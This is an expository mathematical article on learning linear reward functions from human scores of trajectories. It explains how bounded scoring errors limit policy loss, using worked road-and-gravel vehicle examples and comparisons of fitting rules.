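# How bounded errors in human scores affect learned rewards and the policies built on them

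## Learning a reward from scored behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying to maximize a numerical reward. Someone has to supply the rule for calculating that reward, and for many tasks nobody can specify it with confidence. Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave highway driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A good driver balances speed, following distance, pedestrians, choice of lane and much else, and Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, did not believe they could weight these factors exactly.

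Reward learning infers a reward from something people can supply more easily than the reward itself. In one version, people watch recordings of behaviour and give each recording a score. A program fits a reward that reproduces the scores, and a planner then looks for the behaviour that maximises this reward. Errors in people's scores affect the fitted reward and, through it, the behaviour the planner chooses. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) proves a limit on the resulting loss under a particular mathematical model of tasks, rewards and scores.

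### States, policies and rewards

A Markov decision process is a standard model of a task that unfolds in steps. At each step the world is in some state, such as the square a vehicle occupies on a map. The agent picks an action, such as driving north, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function assigns a number to each state.

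A policy maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. The same policy can produce different trajectories because the starting state and the transitions may be random.

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward received $t$ steps after the start by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten. An agent that received a reward of 1 at every step forever would collect a discounted total of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The value of a policy is the average discounted sum of the rewards it collects.

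A state feature is a number that describes a state, for example the share of a map square that is road. With $k$ features, each state $s$ has a list of $k$ numbers, $\phi(s)$. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a fixed reward weight and adds the results:

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s) = w \cdot \phi(s).$$

The weights express the trade-offs. If road has weight 0.5 and gravel has weight 0.4, a step on gravel is worth four fifths of a step on road.

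Linearity makes the value of a policy $\pi$ easy to write down:

$$V(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

The first equality is the definition of value, and the second substitutes the linear reward. The third moves the weights outside the sum and the average, which is valid because the weights are the same at every step. The remaining factor, $\mu(\pi)$, is a list of $k$ numbers, the expected discounted sum of each feature. Abbeel and Ng call these numbers feature expectations; here they are called feature totals for short. A policy's value depends on the policy only through its feature totals, so two policies with the same totals are equally good under every choice of weights, even if they follow quite different routes.

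The same algebra holds for a single recorded run. If $\psi(\tau)$ is the vector of discounted feature sums along trajectory $\tau$, the discounted reward along it is $w\cdot\psi(\tau)$. These weights also determine the reward of a single state, so a reviewer who scores only complete runs still indirectly reveals the reward of each state. Burchfiel and colleagues build on this point.

### Demonstrating and judging

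The older way to learn a reward is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person demonstrates the task well and a program searches for a reward that would explain the demonstrations. The algorithm of Abbeel and Ng keeps a growing collection of policies. In each round it finds the feature weights under which the demonstrator's total reward exceeds that of every policy in the collection by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator more than a small margin. At least one policy in the collection then performs almost as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own weights, even though the algorithm may never recover those weights.

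Learning a reward from demonstrations makes the learner depend on the demonstrator's skill. Many rewards can also explain the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. A reward that fits the demonstrations on one map may therefore lead to bad behaviour on another.

In the approach of Burchfiel and colleagues, a reviewer must be able to score a finished run reliably but need not be able to perform the task. The reviewer, the machine or a third party may have produced the run. It doesn't have to be a good run, since an accurate low score is as informative about the reward's weights as an accurate high one. The program needs no model of how the demonstrator's body or vehicle moves, and it has to solve the planning problem only once, after it has learned the reward.

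El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) point out in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an organisation can have an expert score the logs of a system already in use. They also observe that some methods of learning from demonstrations need bad or random runs for contrast, which people find hard to produce on demand.

One study measured how poor demonstrations must be before learning from scores works better than learning from demonstrations. It used randomly generated decision processes with 100 states, in which a simulated demonstrator acted optimally in some states and at random in the rest. A version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matched score-based learning only when the demonstrator was optimal in about 60% of states with 300 trajectories, and about 80% with 500. A more recent imitation algorithm, SCIRL, needed about 40% with 300 trajectories and 55% with 500. Scoring's advantage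 over imitation therefore grows with the amount of data, at least when a formula supplies the scores. The comparison did not account for human reviewers' time or mistakes.

### The procedure

The method comes from research on spoken dialogue systems, programs that hold a conversation with a caller. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, introduced it under the name "distance minimisation". The paper that later researchers usually credit is the follow-up, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013), *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*. Burchfiel and colleagues call the method DM-IRL, for distance minimisation inverse reinforcement learning, and the 2016 paper by El Asri, Geist and colleagues renames it SBIRL, for score-based inverse reinforcement learning. The procedure is the same under all these names:

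1. Collect $r$ trajectories, from any policy or mixture of policies.
2. For each trajectory $\tau_i$, compute the feature totals $\psi(\tau_i) = \sum_t \gamma^t\phi(s_t)$ and write them as row $i$ of a matrix $M$, which then has $r$ rows and $k$ columns.
3. Ask the reviewer for one number per trajectory and stack these given scores in a list $\tilde v$.
4. Find the learned weights $\hat w$ that bring the predicted scores $M\hat w$ as close as possible to $\tilde v$.
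5. Compute the policy that is best under the learned reward $\hat R(s) = \hat w\cdot\phi(s)$.

Step 4 is ordinary linear regression. "Close" usually means that the sum of squared gaps is as small as possible, though one can instead minimise the largest gap. Burchfiel and colleagues minimised squared gaps in their experiments because doing so takes less computation and is less sensitive to a few outlying scores.

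The regression has a unique answer only if at least $k$ trajectories have linearly independent feature totals. If two features always rise and fall together, no set of scores can show which of them the reviewer cares about. El Asri and colleagues had this problem in 2012 because one phase of their dialogues always followed another. They penalised large weights (Tikhonov regularisation), which selects one answer from the many that fit. Burchfiel and colleagues had a more extreme case in one experiment, with about 63,000 image features and at most 30 trajectories. They used the lasso, a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero.

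When the scores are exact and the trajectories varied enough, the regression recovers the true reward, as it did in the simulated tests of *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (2020). Real ratings are harder to fit. The 2012 study used 740 calls to a telephone system that booked technicians' visits for landline faults. Callers gave each call an overall rating between −1 and 1. El Asri and colleagues fitted the reward to 540 calls, and its predictions for the other 200 differed from the ratings by 0.29 on average. When they replaced the ratings with scores calculated by a formula from quantities the system recorded, the average error fell to 0.07.

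Some of the learned reward's errors in predicting the human ratings came from callers who accepted an appointment other than the one they had planned. These callers rated the call badly, but the system logged a successful booking. No feature recorded the difference, so no choice of weights could reproduce the low ratings.

Early evidence that fitting a reward to scores leads to better behaviour is modest. In the 2013 experiment, El Asri and colleagues simulated 600 conversations about restaurants, scored them by formula and trained a policy on the fitted reward. That policy averaged 0.062 on the same formula, compared with 0.007 for a policy trained on the raw score, given all at once at the end of each conversation. Both figures have margins of about 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance.

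The 2016 paper by El Asri and colleagues has a clearer result, for a system that negotiates appointments. The scores came from a statistical model of real users' ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. A policy learned from 1,500 simulated dialogues scored 8.45, against 8.27 for a hand-written policy. It did so by shortening the average conversation from 6.5 turns to 4.8, while the measure of task completion fell from 0.88 to 0.79. Real callers might welcome that trade-off, but the comparison didn't test this because its callers were also simulated.

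### What a score has to mean

The regression makes sense only if a score approximates the discounted sum of the reviewer's own rewards along the trajectory. Burchfiel and colleagues state this assumption and defend it as the counterpart of reinforcement learning's assumption that the quantity worth maximising is a discounted sum. This defence is reasonable up to a point. A person who does not judge trajectories by a discounted sum is a poor fit for the whole framework, whichever learning method is used.

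Even someone who cares about each moment of a run in the way the model requires may not add the moments up when asked for a score. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) cites psychological studies of how people rate past experiences as evidence that simple summation is unrealistic. People give extra weight to contrasts and to the most recent moments, a pattern called the peak-end rule. Discounting makes the mismatch worse. With a factor of 0.9, the twentieth step after the start counts for about 12% as much as the first, whereas a reviewer swayed by the ending weights the run nearly the other way round.

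Researchers disagree about how literally to take human ratings. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use only the order of the ratings. A run rated "good" should have a higher predicted total than one rated "neutral", by any amount. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) includes a regression on the ratings, on the ground that they can carry scalar meaning that is lost when they are treated only as classes. Ratings used only for their order need not be sums on a common scale. They can still be wrong, however, and the theorems of Kharyal and colleagues assume that people sort the runs into classes without mistakes.

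The gap between the reported number and the true one is the scoring error. If $w$ now stands for the reviewer's own, "true" weights, trajectory $i$ has the true score $v_i = w\cdot\psi(\tau_i)$, and the reviewer reports

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \eta_i,$$

where $\eta_i$ is the scoring error. Burchfiel and colleagues name three sources of it. One is inconsistency: the same reviewer, shown the same run on another day, gives another number. Another is bias, such as a lasting soft spot for runs that look daring. The last is rounding, which happens whenever the form allows only whole numbers or one to five stars, and which adds at most half the width of a step.

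Whether an error repeats when a reviewer scores the same run again will matter later. Day-to-day inconsistency that favours neither high nor low scores is independent error, drawn afresh at each scoring with mean zero. Bias is systematic error, which repeats and may be common to many reviewers. Rounding looks random across a large set of runs, and El Asri and colleagues model it that way in their simulations, but a reviewer with a steady opinion of one run will round it to the same number every time. The 2016 analysis by El Asri and colleagues assumes the noise has mean zero, while Burchfiel and colleagues assume nothing about its distribution and use only its maximum size.

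Human data seldom show which sort of error is present. Kharyal and colleagues had eight people rate recordings of simulated robots and let them choose how many rating classes to use, which ranged from 4 to 12. The participants often gave different ratings to runs that earned similar amounts of the simulator's built-in reward. They may have been inconsistent, or they may have cared about something that the built-in reward leaves out, in which case the ratings contained no mistake.

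### A vehicle on road and gravel

A small example shows how an error in the scores can affect the choice of policy. It simplifies a test by Burchfiel and colleagues, who divided a satellite image into 1,350 squares and had a simulated reviewer use rewards of 10 for road, 1 for grass, 0 for dirt, −5 for shrubs and −10 for trees.

In this example, the vehicle meets only road and gravel. Each square has two features, the share of it that is road and the share that is gravel. The discount factor is 0.9. By the sum worked out earlier, a long run entirely on road has feature totals of (10, 0), and one entirely on gravel has (0, 10). A long run on squares that are each half road and half gravel has (5, 5). The reviewer's true weights are 0.5 for road and 0.4 for gravel, so the reviewer mildly prefers road.

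The given scores do not reflect that preference. Suppose that driving on gravel looks more skilful on the recordings, and that the reviewer rewards the appearance of skill without meaning to:

| Trajectory | Feature totals (road, gravel) | True score | Given score | Scoring error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All road | (10, 0) | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| All gravel | (0, 10) | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Half and half | (5, 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

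The vehicle must later drive on a different map, where it can follow one of two policies. Policy A keeps mostly to the road and has feature totals of (8, 2), so its true value is $0.5\times 8 + 0.4\times 2 = 4.8$. Policy B keeps mostly to the gravel and has totals of (2, 8), so its true value is $0.5\times 2 + 0.4\times 8 = 4.2$. A is the right choice by the reviewer's standards, and a planner that picked B would lose 0.6 in true value.

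## Deriving the limit on policy loss

For the vehicle on road and gravel, the regression finds weights of 0.4 for road and 0.5 for gravel. These weights exactly reproduce the reviewer's scores of 4, 5 and 4.5 for the three runs. Under the learned reward, policy A is worth $0.4\times 8 + 0.5\times 2 = 4.2$ and policy B is worth $0.4\times 2 + 0.5\times 8 = 4.8$, so the planner picks B, at a loss of 0.6 by the reviewer's own standards. Burchfiel and colleagues proved a limit on such a loss, given the size of the errors in the scores and in the fit.

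### The two errors

Besides its true score $v_i$ and given score $\tilde v_i$, each scored trajectory has a predicted score, $\hat w\cdot\psi(\tau_i)$. The scoring-error bound is the largest gap between a true score and a given one, and the regression error is the largest gap between a given score and a predicted one:

$$\delta = \max_i |v_i - \tilde v_i|, \qquad \varepsilon = \max_i |\hat w\cdot\psi(\tau_i) - \tilde v_i|.$$

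Anyone with the scores and the learned weights can calculate $\varepsilon$, but calculating $\delta$ requires the true scores, which are known only in invented examples. In the vehicle example, $\delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. The fit is perfect because a linear reward can represent the error in the scores, which give gravel too much credit and road too little.

For a single scored trajectory, the gap between truth and prediction is at most the sum of the two errors:

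$$|v_i - \hat w\cdot\psi(\tau_i)| \;\le\; |v_i - \tilde v_i| + |\tilde v_i - \hat w\cdot\psi(\tau_i)| \;\le\; \delta + \varepsilon. \qquad (1)$$

By the triangle inequality, the gap between the true score and the prediction is at most the gap between the true score and the given score plus the gap between the given score and the prediction. The rest of the proof extends this limit from the scored runs to policies that nobody has scored.

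### From scored runs to unscored policies

Let $p$ be any list of $k$ feature totals, such as the totals of a policy. Suppose that the totals of the $r$ scored trajectories, each multiplied by some non-negative weight $\alpha_i$, add up to $p$:

$$p = \sum_{i=1}^r \alpha_i\,\psi(\tau_i), \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0.$$

Often many sets of weights work. We can use a linear programme to find one with the smallest possible sum. We call that sum $\alpha$, the coverage factor of $p$.

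**Theorem 1.** The true and learned values of $p$ differ by at most $\alpha(\delta+\varepsilon)$.

The proof is one chain:

$$
\begin{aligned}
|w\cdot p - \hat w\cdot p|
&= \Big|\sum_i \alpha_i\big(w\cdot\psi(\tau_i) - \hat w\cdot\psi(\tau_i)\big)\Big| \\
&\le \sum_i \alpha_i\,\big|v_i - \hat w\cdot\psi(\tau_i)\big| \\
&\le \sum_i \alpha_i(\delta+\varepsilon) \;=\; \alpha(\delta+\varepsilon).
\end{aligned}
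$$

The first line replaces $p$ by the combination of scored trajectories and uses the linearity of both rewards. The next line applies the triangle inequality, and the $\alpha_i$ come outside the absolute value because they are nonnegative. The last line applies (1) to each trajectory and adds up the weights.

Some feature totals can be obtained only by subtracting one run's totals from another's. For these cases, Burchfiel and colleagues add a copy of every run to the data, with its feature totals and score multiplied by −1. Each copy has errors of the same size as the original, so the same proof applies.

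By linearity, if a policy's totals are a mixture of the totals of scored runs, the error in its learned value is the same mixture of the errors at those runs. Policy A, with totals (8, 2), is 80% of the all-road run and 20% of the all-gravel run. The predictions for those runs are off by −1 and +1, respectively, so the learned value of A is off by $0.8\times(-1) + 0.2\times 1 = -0.6$. This is smaller in size than the error of 1 that the theorem allows, because the two errors have opposite signs and partly cancel.

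Such cancellation is not certain, and the theorem cannot be improved without further knowledge of the errors. Once the mirror images are in the data, the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that for every $p$ there is a pattern of scoring errors, none larger than $\delta$, for which the regression can fit the resulting scores exactly and the learned value of $p$ is off by the full $\alpha\delta$.

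Keeping the individual errors in the derivation, instead of replacing them with their maxima, gives the tighter limit $\sum_i \alpha_i(|\eta_i| + |\text{residual}_i|)$, where the residual is the gap between the given and predicted scores for run $i$. A badly scored run then affects a policy's limit only in proportion to its weight in that policy's combination. The residuals are known after the fit, so $\sum_i \alpha_i|\text{residual}_i|$ can replace the looser $\alpha\varepsilon$ even when the $\eta_i$ are unknown.

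### From errors in value to a loss

Write $\pi^*$ for the policy that is best under the true weights and $\hat\pi$ for the one that is best under the learned weights. The policy loss is $V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi)$. Adding and subtracting the learned value of each policy splits it into three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;=\;& \underbrace{w\cdot\mu(\pi^*) - \hat w\cdot\mu(\pi^*)}_{\text{undervaluation of the best policy}} \\
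&+ \underbrace{\hat w\cdot\mu(\pi^*) - \hat w\cdot\mu(\hat\pi)}_{\text{at most } 0} \\
&+ \underbrace{\hat w\cdot\mu(\hat\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overvaluation of the chosen policy}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The middle part cannot be positive, because the planner chose $\hat\pi$ for having the highest learned value. Theorem 1 limits the undervaluation and the overvaluation, each with its own coverage factor. The general result is therefore

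$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big(\alpha(\pi^*) + \alpha(\hat\pi)\big)(\delta+\varepsilon).$$

The convex hull of the scored trajectories is the set of all weighted averages of their feature totals. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so a policy whose totals lie in the hull has a coverage factor of at most 1. This gives the result as Burchfiel and colleagues state it.

**Theorem 2.** If the feature totals of $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ both lie in the convex hull of those of the scored trajectories, the policy loss is at most $2(\delta+\varepsilon)$.

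The limit has a factor of 2 because errors on two policies can contribute to a wrong choice. The learned reward can make the best policy look worse than it is by up to $\delta+\varepsilon$, and a poor one look better by up to the same amount. In the vehicle example, A looks 0.6 worse than it is and B looks 0.6 better. The middle part is $4.2 - 4.8 = -0.6$, so the three parts sum to the actual loss, $0.6 - 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.6$. The limit is $2(1+0) = 2$.

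El Asri and colleagues use the same three-part split in their 2016 analysis. The same factor of two appears whenever someone picks the option with the highest estimated value and the estimates are imperfect. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) note in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* that if a learner must pick one of many actions and its estimates are all within some distance of the truth, the action it picks is worse than the best by at most twice that distance. They also use a 1994 theorem by Singh and Yee about policies that take, in every state, the action with the highest estimated long-run value. If those estimates err by at most $e$, the policy loses at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20e$ for a discount factor of 0.9. The extra factor of ten is there because the policy can make a new mistake at every step. Theorem 2 omits this factor because $\delta$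 and $\varepsilon$ already measure errors in the total for a whole run.

The proof assumes that the planner finds the best policy for the learned reward. If it returns a policy whose learned value is $\kappa$ lower, the middle part can be as large as $\kappa$, and the limit on the loss rises by $\kappa$.

### A case that reaches the limit

A small change to the example raises the loss from 0.6 to the limit of 2. The true weights are now 0.55 for road and 0.35 for gravel, so the all-road run has a true score of 5.5 and the all-gravel run 3.5. The reviewer gives both runs 4.5. The scoring errors are −1 and +1, so $\delta$ is again 1. Weights of 0.45 and 0.45 fit both scores exactly, so $\varepsilon = 0$.

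Suppose the next map offers two routes, one entirely on road and the other entirely on gravel. Both score 4.5 under the learned reward. If the planner breaks the tie by choosing gravel, the loss is $5.5 - 3.5 = 2$, exactly $2\delta$.

The example does not depend on the tie. If road has a true score of 5.49 and a given score of 4.49, the error is still −1, but the planner strictly prefers gravel and the loss is 1.99. The assumptions of Theorem 2 alone therefore do not imply a bound with a smaller multiple of $\delta$.

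### What the fitting rule adds

Theorem 2 holds for any learned weights, regardless of how the program found them. To apply it, one measures $\varepsilon$ after the fit and substitutes the value into the theorem. A limit that holds before any scores are collected requires a bound on $\varepsilon$, which depends on what the regression minimises.

One option is to minimise the largest residual. The true weights $w$ are among the candidates the regression considers, and their largest residual is $\delta$ by definition. The fitted weights do at least as well on this measure, so

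$$\varepsilon = \max_i|\hat w\cdot\psi(\tau_i) - \tilde v_i| \;\le\; \max_i|w\cdot\psi(\tau_i) - \tilde v_i| = \delta.$$

Inside the convex hull, the policy loss is then at most $2(\delta+\delta) = 4\delta$.

Least squares minimises the sum of squared residuals instead. The same comparison with the true weights gives

$$\varepsilon^2 \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^r(\hat w\cdot\psi(\tau_i)-\tilde v_i)^2 \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^r(w\cdot\psi(\tau_i)-\tilde v_i)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^r\eta_i^2 \;\le\; r\delta^2.$$

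The largest squared residual under the fitted weights is at most the sum of their squared residuals, which is at most the sum for the true weights. The sum for the true weights is at most $r\delta^2$, because each of the $r$ scoring errors is at most $\delta$. Hence $\varepsilon \le \sqrt r\,\delta$, and the loss is at most $2(1+\sqrt r)\delta$. This bound is about $13\delta$ for 30 trajectories and $22\delta$ for 100.

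The guarantee gets worse as scores accumulate, and a least-squares fit can too. Take a single feature, the amount of road, with a true weight of 0.4. Ninety-nine runs have a road total of 1 and one run has a total of 9. The reviewer scores every short run 1 too low, at −0.6, and the long run 1 too high, at 4.6. Least squares gives a weight of −0.1, because the many short runs together outweigh the long one. It then predicts −0.9 for the long run, which differs from the score by 5.5, so $\varepsilon = 5.5$ although $\delta = 1$. A planner choosing between totals of 9 and 1 picks 1 and loses $0.4\times 8 = 3.2$ in true reward. Minimising the largest residual would have recovered 0.4 exactly, since a higher weight worsens the fit to the short runs and a lower one worsens the fit to the long run.

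Burchfiel and colleagues point out that minimising the largest residual would match their analysis exactly, and they suggest it for problems without noise. They still use least squares, citing computation and outliers, but these two reasons are not equally strong.

Least squares has a computational advantage because it has a closed-form solution. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, write the alternative as a linear programme that minimises a number $t$ such that every residual lies between $-t$ and $t$. With 30 runs and five features, the advantage is small because a modern computer solves either problem almost at once.

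Outliers are the better reason to prefer least squares to minimising the largest residual. Suppose ten runs have identical feature totals and a true score of 4, and the reviewer gives nine of them 4 and the tenth, by mistake, 9. Any fit must predict the same number for all ten. Least squares predicts the mean, 4.5, which is off by 0.5. Minimising the largest residual gives the midpoint of the extremes, 6.5, which is off by 2.5. Yet the second fit has the smaller $\varepsilon$, 2.5 against 4.5, so it has the smaller limit under Theorem 2 even though its reward is less accurate.

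A single scoring error still moves the least-squares fit by half a point. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe penalties that are less sensitive to outliers than squared penalties because they grow only linearly for large residuals, such as the Huber penalty.

The $4\delta$ guarantee also leaves room for bad luck, as four scored runs are enough to show. The true weights here are 0.65 for road and 0.25 for gravel, and two of the runs cover mixed ground with the same totals, (5, 5):

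| Trajectory | True score | Given score | Predicted by weights (0.45, 0.45) | Predicted by weights (0.55, 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All road | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| All gravel | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Mixed, run 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Mixed, run 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Every scoring error has size 1. The mixed runs have the same totals but their scores differ by 2, so no weights can bring the largest residual below 1. Both pairs of weights in the table give a largest residual of 1, and a program that minimises the largest residual may return either. If it returns (0.45, 0.45), road and gravel tie, and a planner that picks gravel loses $6.5 - 2.5 = 4$, the full $4\delta$. Least squares has a unique solution here, (0.55, 0.35), and with those weights the planner picks the road and loses nothing. Neither method is better for every pattern of errors.

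A better rule than either could at most halve the worst-case error in the estimates. Lattimore and colleagues analyse a learner that can observe the rewards of $q$ actions, when every reward is within $\zeta$ of a linear function of the action's features. If the learner chooses the best $q$ actions and fits their rewards with no residual larger than $\zeta$, its estimates are within $(1+2\lambda)\zeta$ of the truth for all actions, where $\lambda$ corresponds to the largest coverage factor of any action. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below $(1+\lambda)\zeta$ from $q$ actions, which is more than half the first bound.

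Choosing which runs to score can help least squares. Lattimore and colleagues show that if one picks the scored options by an optimal-design calculation and weights them accordingly, errors of size up to $\delta$ shift no estimate by more than $\sqrt{2k}\,\delta$, where $k$ is the number of features. This bound does not depend on the number of scores. It holds even if the errors are not random, but the true reward must be exactly linear. With five features, the factor is about 3.2 and the calculation calls for about 25 scored runs at most. Applied to a pool of recorded runs, the method would cover every policy in the convex hull of that pool, with a loss of at most $6.3\delta$. The 99 short runs and one long run were not planned this way, and the reviewer spent almost all their effort on runs that reveal little about the weight.

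### When the limit is empty

No policy can lose more than the difference in true value between the best and worst available policies. If $2(\delta+\varepsilon)$ exceeds that difference, the limit is correct but useless, because every policy satisfies it.

This happens in the vehicle example, where the choice on the new map is between 4.8 and 4.2, a spread of 0.6, and the limit is 2. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the theorem gives no information unless the scoring-error bound is below 0.3. It then guarantees that the better policy is chosen, because a loss smaller than 0.6 can only be zero. With many policies to choose from, the theorem rules out every policy whose true value is more than $2(\delta+\varepsilon)$ below the best.

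For policies inside the convex hull, the true value lies between the lowest and highest true scores of the scored runs, so the limit can be compared with the range of those scores. If rounding is the only error, and the form reports each true score as the middle of one of five equal bins, $\delta$ is a tenth of the range. The $4\delta$ guarantee then allows a loss of 40% of the range. The least-squares guarantee for 30 runs allows 130%, which is more than the largest possible loss, although the $\varepsilon$ measured after the fit may give a lower limit.

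Burchfiel and colleagues tested this case on their satellite map, with 30 random trajectories, five bins and least squares. The learned policies averaged more than 0.8 of the best policy's reward, on a scale where the lowest reward of any state counts as zero. Rounding errors evidently did far less harm in this test than the worst case allows. The scale raises every policy's score somewhat, since even a poor route earns more than the lowest possible reward at most steps.

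### Size without randomness

The scoring errors enter the proof only in inequality (1), and only through their largest absolute value. They need not average to zero, be independent from one score to the next, or follow a probability distribution. The theorem holds even if someone who knows the features and the next map picks the errors to do the most damage.

The limit therefore covers systematic error, but it also treats harmless and harmful errors alike. Suppose the reviewer in the original vehicle example had generously added 1 to each of the three scores. The fit would give weights of 0.6 and 0.5, the planner would pick A, and the loss would be zero. The reviewer who over-credits gravel causes a loss of 0.6. In both cases $\delta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0$ and the limit is 2. The average scoring error does not distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones either, since it is 1 for the generous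 reviewer and 0 for the one who over-credits gravel.

Leaving out the middle part of the three-part split shows what separates the two cases:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; (\hat w - w)\cdot\big(\mu(\hat\pi) - \mu(\pi^*)\big).$$

Only errors that favour the chosen policy over the best one can cause a loss. Generous scoring raised both policies by the same amount, so it cancelled in the difference. However, using this sharper inequality requires knowing the direction of the error in the weights, while Theorem 2 requires only the size of the error at the scored runs.

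Because $\delta$ is a maximum, each additional scored run either leaves it unchanged or raises it, so in this analysis more runs help only by improving coverage. Burchfiel and colleagues say they did not study how the loss falls with the number of trajectories because they assume nothing about where the trajectories come from. El Asri and colleagues assume mean-zero errors and independently drawn trajectories, and they obtain a limit that tightens as the number of scores grows.

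## Checking that the scored trajectories cover the policies

Extra scored runs improve coverage when they lower the coverage factor of the policies that the planner has to compare. The linear programme that gives the coverage factor of feature totals $p$ minimises a sum subject to linear equations and inequalities:

$$\alpha(p) = \min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_r}\ \sum_{i=1}^r \alpha_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^r \alpha_i\,\psi(\tau_i) = p, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0.$$

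Without the condition $\alpha_i \ge 0$, positive and negative weights could cancel in the sum while the errors they multiply may not. Weights of 2 and −1 add up to 1, but if the two runs have errors of equal size and opposite sign, the combined error is three times that size. The negated copies of runs and scores avoid this because they let a run be subtracted using a positive weight. *Volumetric Spanners* (Hazan, Karnin and Meka, 2013), which studies which points to measure when learning a linear function, relies on the same symmetry, since reversing the sign of an estimate at $x$ gives an estimate at $-x$.

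### Beyond the scored behaviour

The copies can be necessary even when all features are positive, although Burchfiel and colleagues consider them unnecessary in that case. Suppose the reviewer of the vehicle has scored only two runs, with road and gravel totals of (8, 2) and (5, 5), and policy B has totals of (2, 8). No combination of the two runs with non-negative weights contains more gravel than road, so the programme has no solution without the copies. Adding them gives the solution $(2, 8) = 2\times(5, 5) - (8, 2)$, with $\alpha = 3$.

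Theorem 1 then limits the error in B's learned value to $3(\delta+\varepsilon)$, and errors of that size can occur. Under the true weights of 0.5 and 0.4, the two runs have true scores of 4.8 and 4.5. If the reviewer gives them 3.8 and 5.5, each score is off by 1, and weights of about 0.27 and 0.83 fit both scores exactly. These weights give B a learned value of 7.2, which is 3 above its true value of 4.2. The coverage factor also multiplies the regression error, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 would raise the limit from 3 to 4.5.

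If the new map contains sand and no scored run crossed any, the programme has no solution even with the copies. The scores then don't constrain the weight of sand, and the theorem gives no limit for a policy that crosses it. The same problem arises in an experiment by Burchfiel and colleagues that used about 63,000 image features. The feature totals of 30 runs span at most 30 dimensions, and a new policy's totals would lie in that span only by coincidence. With 30 exact scores, the lasso still found policies that earned more than 0.88 of the best policy's reward, but Theorem 1 cannot explain this result.

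### Short recordings

Recordings end, whereas the policies in the model run forever. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, every recording has ten steps, and one feature equals 1 in every state. Its total along a recording is $1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^9 = (1-0.9^{10})/(1-0.9) \approx 6.51$, while its total for any policy is 10. The equation for this feature therefore fixes the sum of the weights:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i = \frac{1}{1-0.9^{10}} \approx 1.54.$$

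If the solution also uses negated copies, $\alpha$ is even larger. Even a policy with exactly the same mix of terrain as the recordings lies outside their convex hull. When both policies have a coverage factor of 1.54, the loss is at most about $3.1(\delta+\varepsilon)$ instead of $2(\delta+\varepsilon)$. The vehicle has this problem without an explicit constant feature, because the shares of road and gravel add up to 1 on every square.

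For recordings of $T$ steps, the factor is $1/(1-\gamma^T)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it falls to 1.14 at 20 steps and 1.01 at 44. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 10.5 at 10 steps and falls to 1.01 at about 460.

The harm depends on how scoring errors change with the length of a run. A reviewer who misjudges every run by a tenth of the highest possible score makes smaller errors on shorter runs. These errors shrink by the same factor that $\alpha$ grows, so $\alpha\delta$ stays the same. Errors of a fixed size do more damage on shorter runs.

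### The zero of the rating scale

In the model, a run whose feature totals are all zero has a true score of zero. Ratings of one to five stars have no such zero point, and neither do scores from a reviewer who starts every run at "average" and adjusts from there. If the reviewer adds the same constant to every score, the regression has to fit that constant using the features.

That is harmless when all runs have the same length and the features add up to 1 in every state, because all the weights then rise equally. It can reverse a preference when the runs' lengths differ. In the table, the gravel run stops after about seven steps, and the reviewer adds 2 to every true score.

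| Trajectory | Feature totals (road, gravel) | True score | Given score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All road, long | (10, 0) | 5 | 7 |
| All gravel, short | (0, 5) | 2 | 4 |
| Half and half, long | (5, 5) | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Least squares gives weights of about 0.68 for road and 0.71 for gravel, so the planner prefers gravel. The added 2 points are a larger share of the short run's score, and the regression attributes them to gravel.

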